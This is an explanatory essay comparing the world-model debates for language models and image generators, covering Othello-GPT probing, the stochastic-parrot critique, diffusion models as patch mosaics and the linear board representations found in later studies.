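# World models in image generators and language models: how the two debates compare

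## How language models and image generators work, and the question asked of both

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An image generator is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train both on enormous collections of things people have made, text for language models and captioned pictures for image generators. Since about 2020, researchers have argued about what the networks learn from this training. They may learn only surface statistics, which are correlations among words or pixels, without representing what those words or pixels are about. Or some of a network's internal numbers may track the thing described, such as the position in a board game, the location of a city, or the distance from the camera to a wall. Facts of this kind make up what researchers call a world state. The debate began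 with language models, and some of the same researchers extended it to image generators around 2023.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A chatbot produces its whole answer by repeating these steps.

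Each token starts as a list of numbers from a table, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step that mixes in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step that transforms the result at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the list rather than replacing it (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). After the last layer, a final calculation turns the numbers at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

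The numbers at the layers in between are called activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "activations" and "representations" interchangeably, as is common. But the word "representations" assumes that the activations represent something, which is the point in dispute.

This kind of training is "self-supervised", meaning that the right answers come from the data, so nobody has to label it. The training software hides the next word, the network assigns probabilities to the possible words, and the text shows which one was correct.

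### Pictures out of noise

Stable Diffusion is an open-source image generator that combines three networks. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

The first is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which compresses and decompresses pictures. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, it shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, about a forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original. Rombach and colleagues observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail too fine for people to notice. They had the VAE handle that detail so that the part of the system that needs the most computation could work on what the picture shows and how its parts fit together.

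The second network, a text encoder named CLIP, converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers. The third generates the picture. During training, software adds a random amount of noise to a compressed picture and has the network predict that noise. The training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the software removes part of it, and the cycle repeats. At each of these denoising steps, the prompt enters through cross-attention, which lets positions in the picture draw on the encoded words. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), a study of whether Stable Diffusion represents the geometry of its scenes, used fifteen steps. After the last step, the VAE decodes the cleaned-up grid into pixels in a single pass.

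This too is self-supervised, because the right answer is the noise that the software added. People wrote the captions, but the network receives them as input and doesn't have to predict them.

Diffusion models differ from language models in two ways that affect almost every later comparison. A language model makes one pass through its layers for each token, whereas a diffusion model processes the whole picture repeatedly, so a researcher looking for a representation has to choose a denoising step as well as a layer. The activations also have a different shape. In Stable Diffusion they form grids, from 64 by 64 cells down to 8 by 8, that line up with regions of the picture, so left, right, above and below are built into the design. An ordinary language model has no such layout for a map or a game board, so any spatial arrangement in its activations must come from training.

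The two architectures have since become more similar. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two later generators, use a transformer as the denoising network, according to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026). But the best-known evidence about depth comes from the first version of Stable Diffusion, which uses an older type of network with some attention layers.

### What nobody tells the models

The central example in the debate about language models is Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer that has never processed a word of English. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on transcripts of the board game Othello, each a list of moves, to predict the next move.

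Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap a disc passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

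An Othello transcript records only the squares where players place discs. Suppose rows have letters and columns have numbers, with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White answers at C6, which traps the same disc diagonally and turns it white again. The transcript is now "C5, C6", although the disc on D5 has changed colour twice. D5 can never appear in the transcript, because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has sixty tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The tokens also do not give the player's colour, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), an analysis of probing methods, points out that the input does not mark passes.

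So a transcript shows which squares are occupied, but it doesn't directly show which player holds them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a list of moves together with the rules determines exactly one board at every turn. Under different rules, the same list can give a different board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a variant in which a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs, and many transcripts are legal in both games but lead to different positions. Li and colleagues did not give their model the rules or the board.

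Even so, after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues tested for memorisation by removing from the training data every game that opens at C5, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on ordinary test games rose only to 0.02%. This rules out memorisation of whole games, but the model could still be relying on a large collection of rules of thumb, and most of the later argument is about that possibility.

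The claim that nobody told the model about the structure it represents is weaker for models other than Othello-GPT. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps and timelines inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. *From Tokens to States* (2026) presents their result as the same structure as Othello-GPT's board, found at larger scale. However, ordinary prose often mentions which country a city is in, while no Othello transcript describes what is on a square such as D5. Llama-2 therefore had descriptions of geography to learn from, even though no part of its training required it to output a latitude.

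Stable Diffusion falls somewhere between the two. Chen and colleagues chose the first version because its developers trained it without depth information, which they added in the next version. Flat pictures carry traces of depth in perspective, blur and the way near things cover far ones, but the training data don't include measurements of how far away surfaces are. A generated picture also has no real scene behind it, so the "true" depth of its surfaces has to come from another model's estimate, a complication that Othello does not have.

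### Probe, control, intervention

Researchers in both debates train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact about the world state, such as the contents of a square or the distance of a surface, from the activations alone. If the probe does well on cases outside its training data, the activations carry information about that fact. But a flexible probe may be working out the answer itself, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, raises about the first Othello probes, or the answer may be easy to guess from the raw input. Researchers use controls to estimate how much of a probe's success such explanations could account for. The usual control is the same probe applied to a network with random weights. *How High Is 0.6?* uses a control specific to Othello, the board as it would stand if no disc had ever flipped, which shows how well a probe could do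 without tracking flips, the hard part of the game. Even a probe that beats its controls shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers carry out interventions, in which they change the activations until the probe's output matches a different board or scene, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the move or picture changes accordingly.

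### Two meanings of "world model"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the two meanings of "world model". In the older sense, a world model is a simulator, judged by whether its predictions are correct. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds run small-scale models of reality to try out actions before taking them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning to act, gave the idea a technical form. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines such a model as one that takes the current state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward.

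In the newer meaning, a world model is a representation of the current state of the world. Chawla and colleagues report that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside networks, has settled on this meaning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) also adopt it in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their formal definition covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. They note that the systems called world models in reinforcement learning need not contain a world model by this definition.

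Jacob Andreas of MIT devised a scale that helps in comparing claims about world models. Melanie Mitchell illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows where the planets are, followed by an orrery, a clockwork model that shows where they will be next week. The highest is a simulator, which can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe their own definition as one for map-type models. Mitchell knows of little evidence that language models contain anything at the simulator level.

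The part of the language-model debate that examines the inside of the networks mostly uses "world model" in the map sense. Chen and colleagues do the same for Stable Diffusion, which makes sense because a still picture has no next state to forecast. For video generators, the term usually refers to forecasting. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in 2024 when it presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, and critics have judged the claim on those terms. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) holds that video generators are not world models by default, because a user cannot steer what happens in them through actions. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds 3D generators, classes video generators as renderers, whose output is "what a viewer would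 see, not what is".

Evidence for or against a world model in one sense therefore does little to settle whether a network has one in the other sense. Finding a depth map inside Stable Diffusion would not show that any generator can predict how a cup falls, and a video in which the cup falls upwards would not show that the network did not represent the cup's position. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) makes a similar point about failures, noting that a system may infer the right state but draw it badly, or produce convincing footage without a reliable internal state.

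### The same people, and a short chronology

Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, both at Harvard, co-wrote the Othello-GPT paper of 2022 and the Stable Diffusion study of 2023. The second paper opens by citing the debate over language models and lists the Othello result among the evidence for world models. Its acknowledgements thank Kenneth Li and David Bau, who also co-wrote the Othello-GPT paper, for comments on an early draft. Both studies probe the network's activations, compare the results with those from a randomised network, and then use the probe to edit the activations and see how the output changes.

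This makes the agreement between the two results somewhat less impressive than agreement between independent results, because a weakness in the shared method would affect both. There is other evidence on the image side, though. Chen and colleagues credit Gyeongnyeon Kim and others with independently finding depth information in a different diffusion model at about the same time.

- 2020: Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning from it. In the same year Jonathan Ho and colleagues made diffusion practical for high-quality images.
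- 2021: Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published the "stochastic parrots" paper, which gave the sceptical view of language models its name. In December Rombach and colleagues introduced latent diffusion.
- 2022: Li and colleagues released the Othello-GPT study in October. Kim and colleagues' work on depth followed in December.
- 2023: Chen and colleagues probed Stable Diffusion for depth and object layout. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg showed that a simpler, linear probe can read Othello-GPT's board, and Gurnee and Tegmark published their work on Llama-2.
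- 2024: Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed tests of whether a model's implied world is consistent, which shifted attention from what probes can read to how models behave. OpenAI presented Sora.
- 2025: Li, Viégas and Wattenberg published their definition. In December Huang, Li and colleagues, in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, extended probing for 3D structure to video generators.
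- 2026: Chawla and colleagues trained single models on pairs of Othello variants, mixing games from both. In November Cao, Hindupur and Ba, in *From States to Dynamics*, turned from the board to the rules, and tested whether Othello-GPT's activations reveal that a move is illegal and which rule it breaks.

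## The surface-statistics critique applied to text and to images

The best-known criticism of language models comes from two papers co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In the first, from 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. By form they meant the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. If someone texts "the kettle's on", the meaning involves a kettle and probably an offer of tea, but a language model's training data would contain only the form, a short string of characters.

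### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller made their case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt turned out. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it can only send the kind of praise B used to send. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus can't help, because the messages never connected the words to the things they refer to.

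The octopus's inability to give useful advice about the bear has proved a poor prediction about machines. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks, after training on far more text about bears than two islanders could send. But those answers do not refute the separate claim that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to.

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no record of what any program does when it runs. They argued that such a model could not learn to run a program. This is the closest of their examples to Othello-GPT. The difference is that in Othello the hidden board determines which moves can come next, so the transcript contains information about the board.

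The later paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), gave the critique its name. It is mainly about problems with ever larger models, including energy use, biased and undocumented training data, and readers who mistake fluent text for meaningful text. It defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that readers supply the coherence, because people interpret language by working out what the writer believes and intends, even when there is no writer.

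Bender and colleagues also denied that a system generating text intends to communicate, or that it has a model of the world or of what its reader is thinking. They reasoned that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a good reason to doubt that a model has intentions towards its readers, but a much weaker reason to deny that it represents the world, because a system could keep track of a chessboard without addressing anybody.

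The two papers therefore contain two claims that people often treat as one. The reference claim is that training on text alone cannot connect words to what they refer to. The stitching claim is that a model's output comes from correlations among the forms in its training data, with no internal model of whatever produced those forms. Either could be true without the other. After years of telegrams, the octopus might have a complete chart of both islands, with every path and spring correctly placed relative to the others, and still not know that the chart showed land. The stitching claim would then be false of the octopus, but the reference claim would still be true.

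### What evidence from inside a network can settle

Probes and interventions test the stitching claim. If a model only combined familiar forms, researchers would not expect to find a separate record of the board in its activations, and they would expect even less that editing this record would change the next move in the right way. Finding the record with a probe is not enough to show that the model represents the board. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

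Interventions have also produced evidence against the stitching claim for models trained on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activations that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly helps produce the model's text, but it represents a single concept, which is much less than a world state.

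None of this has much effect on the reference claim. Researchers supply the labels that identify what a probe recovers from Othello-GPT as a board. Sixty-four lamps that switched on and off under the same rules would produce the same transcripts and, presumably, the same activations, so nothing inside the network determines whether those activations represent discs or lamps.

Some philosophers would give the evidence more weight. Beckmann and Queloz describe a view on which an internal state represents something if it has the function of doing so, and training can give it that function by selecting for states that help the model succeed. If that is right, showing that a model uses a state is part of showing that the state refers to something. However, Bender and Koller's definition requires a speaker's intention, and editing a board representation provides no evidence about that. Bender and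 colleagues suggest a different test for communicative intent, which is whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the system's output, and no experiment on activations could settle that.

### From words to pixels

The reference claim is much weaker for photographs. The word "dog" does not resemble a dog, and English speakers could have settled on another word. A photograph of a dog looks the way it does because light bounced off the animal and into a lens. The dog's shape, shadow and position in front of the sofa constrain the pixels through geometry, without any convention about what stands for what. Image generators also train on drawings and paintings, which do depend on conventions and on what the artist had in mind, but much of their data is connected to real scenes in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words.

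Captions bring part of the problem back. Bender and Koller imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. If asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, it could not connect the question to the picture. Captions supply that link, and Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from data that tie words to something else. But captions often mention things a camera cannot record, such as that a woman is a grandmother or that a bicycle is borrowed. A generator can learn what pictures captioned "grandmother" tend to look like, but that is a correlation between two forms, the word and the image. The objection therefore has little force for the shape of a dog but keeps most of its force for the meaning of "grandmother".

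The stitching claim does not weaken in the same way. A system could assemble convincing pictures from pieces of other pictures without representing any scene, and there is now a detailed mathematical theory of how one class of image generator does this.

### Images as mosaics of training patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) ask how diffusion models can produce new images, when a model that fully achieved its training objective could only copy its training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training images, and the denoiser that does this perfectly has a known formula. Given a noisy picture, this ideal denoiser calculates how likely it is that each training image, plus noise, produced that picture, then averages the training images, weighted by those likelihoods. At first the noise is so heavy that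 many images share the weight. As the noise falls, the closest image gains weight, which moves the picture towards it and increases its weight further, until the picture is an exact copy of one training image. Any originality must therefore come from the model not fully achieving its objective.

The weighting is easiest to see in a version for pictures whose cells take only a few values, which Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, worked out. Suppose each cell can take one of K values. Noise leaves a cell alone with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random value. The weight of a training image is then proportional to

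e^(−βd), with β = log(1 + αK / (1 − α)),

where d is the number of cells in which the image differs from the noisy picture. With two colours and α at 0.5, every differing cell divides the weight by 3. When α reaches 0.9, every differing cell divides it by 19, and near matches crowd out everything else. Bechara and colleagues ran this ideal denoiser and found that its final pictures agreed with the nearest training image in more than 98.8% of cells.

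Kamb and Ganguli explain why real models do better using two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding the same small filters across it. The first is locality, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that if the input shifts, the output shifts with it. Because the filters are the same everywhere, the network has no information about where a window lies, apart from clues at the image's edges. Each property prevents the network from matching the ideal denoiser, so Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that has both.

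The formula is the same weighted average, applied to patches. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding window with every patch of that size, from every position in every training image, and averages the colours at the centres of those patches. Each pixel has its own weights, so the top left of a picture can converge to patches from one training image while the bottom right converges to patches from another. Equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of whole training images. Locality alone would let patches from different images mix, but only in their original positions. With both, a patch can appear anywhere it fits its surroundings.

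The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can return only one or the other. With windows of three by three pixels, the local formula allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own window. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, as do many irregular blobs. A line one pixel wide does not, because the window around each of its pixels contains three pixels of the line's colour and six of the other.

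Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two types of convolutional network and four standard collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces). They gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The median r², where 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.89 and 0.96. The formula isn't trained, and the only thing it needs from the trained networks is the window size. The window is large at the start of denoising and under about five pixels near the end.

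The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. According to the theory, these occur because each window late in the process is too small to cover the whole garment, so a region can develop into a leg whether or not there are already two legs elsewhere.

Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser comes close to literally stitching images together, but not haphazardly, since the same noise always leads to the same picture and each patch has to agree with its neighbours. It also resembles n-gram models, the older language technology that Bender and colleagues contrast with current models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts pooled from all over its training text. Much like the denoiser, it has a small window and ignores position.

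Bechara and colleagues' version uses discrete values, as text does, but they tested it only on images. The formula matched the trained network less closely as the window grew. With eight possible values per cell, the two agreed on the most likely value in 92% of cases for windows of three by three cells, 89% for five by five and 82% for seven by seven. This is probably because the training images contain only a small share of the possible patches. Five thousand small images contain roughly five million patches, while there are about 134 million possible three-by-three patches and vastly more seven-by-seven ones. When no training patch is a good match, the formula does not predict what the network will output.

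### What attention changes

Language models and Stable Diffusion both use attention, which is not confined to a small window. The most relevant result for comparing the two debates is therefore the one for a diffusion model with attention, where the theory does much less well. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula, unchanged, with 100 pictures from such a model, trained on small images of everyday objects, and the median r² fell to 0.77. Even the formula for pure memorisation, which is plainly wrong about these pictures, scored 0.48, so some of the agreement is not evidence that the theory is right.

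Kamb and Ganguli sorted the pictures into three rough groups. In some, the network's output was an incoherent mosaic much like the prediction. In others, it was a coherent picture with little resemblance to the prediction. In the largest group, the network seemed to have formed an object from the predicted mosaic, often by separating a foreground shape from the background and smoothing what lay behind it. A representation of the scene would make such separation possible, but Kamb and Ganguli did not look for one, and they leave the role of attention to future work.

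According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the theory shows that the creativity of diffusion models is a "direct, inevitable consequence of their architecture". The evidence supports this claim for small convolutional networks trained on small images, but not yet for Stable Diffusion, which uses attention, works on compressed images and takes text prompts.

The theory may still apply to more models than its assumptions suggest. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that locality can come from the statistics of the images instead of the architecture, and that the most accurate formula so far adds locality of that kind. If so, a network with attention might behave locally because nearby pixels are the most informative. In the talk *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb says the theory also predicts the output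 of more powerful diffusion models early in their training. Perhaps such models learn patch-matching first, and attention then builds on it.

Kamb and Ganguli's result is also limited, because they derived their formula from the constraints on the network and did not examine its activations. Where the formula predicts a picture almost perfectly, a representation of the scene has little left to explain, but the network could still contain one.

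Both image generators and language models memorise some of their training data. Kamb and Ganguli note that other researchers have found trained diffusion models reproducing training images, and Bender and colleagues cite work that extracted personal information from a language model's training data and found larger models more vulnerable. But memorisation cannot be the main thing image generators do. According to *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), two generators trained on separate halves of a dataset, with no image in common, will often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. Whatever the two models share must come from regularities present in both halves. Those could be facts about how scenes look or just the usual kinds of patch, so the result doesn't show whether image generators model the scene or assemble a mosaic of patches.

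### Replies about understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think the question of whether a model is a parrot is badly put, because a single model can contain several kinds of mechanism. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three grades of it. A model has conceptual understanding if it brings the many descriptions of a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, under one internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such representations into facts and keeps them up to date. Their main example of this is Othello-GPT's representation of the board. Principled understanding requires finding the rule behind a collection of facts.

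Their example of principled understanding is the hardest to reconcile with stitching. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. It added two numbers by combining their rotations, which produced the wrapping automatically. By switching off either the rotation mechanism or everything else, the researchers could also track how the two strategies developed during training. The change happened only when the training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions over memorised cases.

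A sceptic can fairly object that this was a tiny network with one well-defined task. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for expecting something similar in a model trained on ordinary text. The text has to contain enough information about the world, and the pressure to predict the next word has to be strong enough for the model to learn a world model even when a shortcut would do. They thought neither was guaranteed. Beckmann and Queloz agree that shortcuts survive alongside better mechanisms, and recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task. The same advice applies to image generators. Kamb and Ganguli's attention model produced near-mosaics from some noise and coherent objects from other noise, so whether even a single network stitches its images together can depend on the noise it starts from.

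In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical statements that had long been open, and proof-checking software confirmed some of the proofs line by line. A proof that nobody had found cannot have been in the training data, and haphazard recombination is very unlikely to produce a long, valid argument. If the stitching claim means that models can only recombine familiar passages according to which forms tend to go together, these proofs refute it for the systems that wrote them. But they don't show what the systems represented while producing them. As Millière and Buckner argue about benchmarks, knowing which outputs follow from which inputs does not identify the mechanism in between. A network could produce the same proof by representing the mathematical objects or by applying a huge stock of learned rules for manipulating symbols. Search may also explain part of the success, since a system can generate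 many attempts and keep the ones that a checker accepts. To find out what a system represented, researchers would have to probe and edit its activations while it worked.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, also use proofs, but to argue that even a real world model would fall short of understanding. They use "world model" to mean a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, which is close to the simulator sense. Such a model could follow a proof as a series of states and confirm that each step is legal. But the mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people also want to know why the steps come in that order before they will say they understand a proof. Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking the steps does not explain their order or identify which one contains the clever idea.

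Their most vivid example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone enters 641, one domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can explain this only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes didn't fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino. Similarly, a person could picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

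Gupta and Pruthi dispute the inference that a system understands because it has a world model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made that inference in 2023, when he cited Othello-GPT as a reason to believe that language models understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi are not defending the stitching claim, however. They regard world models as an advance on surface correlations, and they leave open whether AI systems might understand things by some other means.

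One reply is that a world model could include abstract facts, so that "641 is prime" would be one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure could count against the idea. That objection seems too broad. A researcher who suspects that a network represents primality has to name the property in advance, train a probe that outperforms the controls, and show that editing the representation changes the output. Any of those steps can fail. The objection is fairer when someone sees a correct answer and only then decides that the network must have represented the right abstraction.

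## Reading boards, maps and depth from activations

Three studies supply most of the evidence that researchers can read a world state from a network's activations. Li and colleagues looked for the board in Othello-GPT. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for locations and dates in Llama-2. Chen and colleagues looked for depth and the outline of the main object in Stable Diffusion. All three studies used linear probes. At its core, a linear probe is a single equation:

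prediction = Wx

Here x is a list of activations and W is a table of weights. The probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If this recovers the label, the network has already done the hard part of the calculation. The network's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could use the information in the same form.

| | Othello-GPT | Llama-2 | Stable Diffusion, version 1 |
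|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Li and colleagues | Gurnee and Tegmark | Chen and colleagues |
| Input | Lists of moves | Names of places, people and works, and headlines | Written prompts and random noise |
| What the probe predicts | The contents of each square | Latitude and longitude, or a date | Main object or background, and depth, across the picture |
| Source of the labels | A program that replays the moves | Databases and archives | Two other neural networks |
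| Untrained-network control | Yes | None reported | Yes |

### The board in black and white

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues' linear probe turned this list into three scores for each square, one each for black, white and empty. A function called softmax then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(Wx)

The probes were trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Even at the best layer, the linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, or roughly thirteen per board on average. In the untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified 27% to 29% of squares.

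The linear probe's 20% error rate is only slightly better than a probe could do by finding the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. Over a whole game, about 53% of squares are empty on average, and a weighted sum can identify them by checking which tokens have appeared in the transcript. Random guesses would be wrong for about half of the remaining 47%, giving an error rate of 23.5%. The linear probe therefore recovered which squares were occupied but very little about the colour of the discs on them, which depends on tracking flips.

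Li and colleagues then gave the probe a hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, lets the probe compute combinations of activations that no weighted sum can produce. The error rate fell to 1.7% at the best layer, about one wrong square per board. In the untrained network, the nonlinear probe was wrong about 25% to 26% of the time, hardly better than the linear one. If the probe's hidden layer could have worked out the board from traces of the moves, it should have done much better there, since even a random network preserves some information about its input.

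The accuracy of the decoded board also varied with the quality of the model. Li and colleagues trained a second version on expert games from a collection of about 140,000. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the version trained on random games, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of the board's squares.

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This would have conflicted with much interpretability research, which assumes that networks store features as directions in activation space. It also left open the possibility that the probe was computing an important part of the board state itself, rather than reading it from the activations.

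### The same board, with mine and yours

The answer came from a weekend project that Neel Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He found a unit in the network that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Since the players alternate, both patterns mean that the opponent holds D1 and the current player holds E2.

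The earlier opening, C5 followed by C6, shows why this matters. In the table below, "mine" means the colour of the player who moves next.

| Square | After Black plays C5 (White moves next) | After White plays C6 (Black moves next) |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | black, yours | white, yours |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |

The disc on D4 stays black but goes from yours to mine. The disc on D5 changes colour but remains yours.

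Suppose the network stores a number s for each occupied square, which is +1 for mine and −1 for yours. A linear probe can read ownership directly from the sign of s. To read the colour, it also needs to take account of whose turn it is. Let t be +1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. A disc is then black when s and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour needs weights a and b and a constant c that make as + bt + c positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Black discs occur with s and t both +1 or both −1, so the probe needs

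a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0.

Adding these gives 2c > 0. White discs occur with s and t of opposite signs, so it also needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0.

Adding these gives 2c < 0. No constant can satisfy both conditions, so no linear probe can read colour from s and t, however much data it has. This is the XOR problem. A probe with a hidden layer can solve it, because |s + t| − 1 equals +1 for black discs and −1 for white ones, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did something like this. If so, the network had computed who held each square, and the probe had only combined that with whose turn it was.

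Coding discs as mine or yours also makes sense given the task. The rule that my new disc must trap some of yours covers both players, whereas coding discs by colour would require one rule for Black's legal moves and another for White's.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested the idea on Li and colleagues' original network. With the new labels, a linear probe correctly predicted 99.6% of squares at the best layer, or about one error in every four boards. With the old labels, a linear probe never exceeded 75%, and even a nonlinear one reached only 98.7%. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, that drew only on one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions in the transcript. A linear probe also identified which discs had flipped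 on the latest move, scoring 0.97 on a measure where 1 means no missed flips and no false alarms.

Their untrained-network control is less useful because it scored only 34% to 37%, well below the 53% or so that a probe could get by always predicting "empty". A better baseline in the same study, which always predicts each square's most common state at that point in the game, scored 61.8%. Li and colleagues' probes of an untrained network scored highest, at 71% to 75%, although they used the colour labels. The new result is well above all of these.

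Before the code turned out to be linear, researchers had made conflicting predictions. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a simpler linear representation. Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

Later studies extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear code for the board in Othello models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello transcripts, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With two million games, the models predicted an illegal move between about 8% and 17% of the time. With the full set of random games, all seven did so less than 0.1% of the time, but error rates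 rose to between about 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary language did not help much and sometimes worsened the results.

Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how the information fits together, so they compared the models with one another. They took last-layer activations from two models and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. In the best cases, the match reached 99%, even when the procedure had no information about which activations came from the same position. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board internally.

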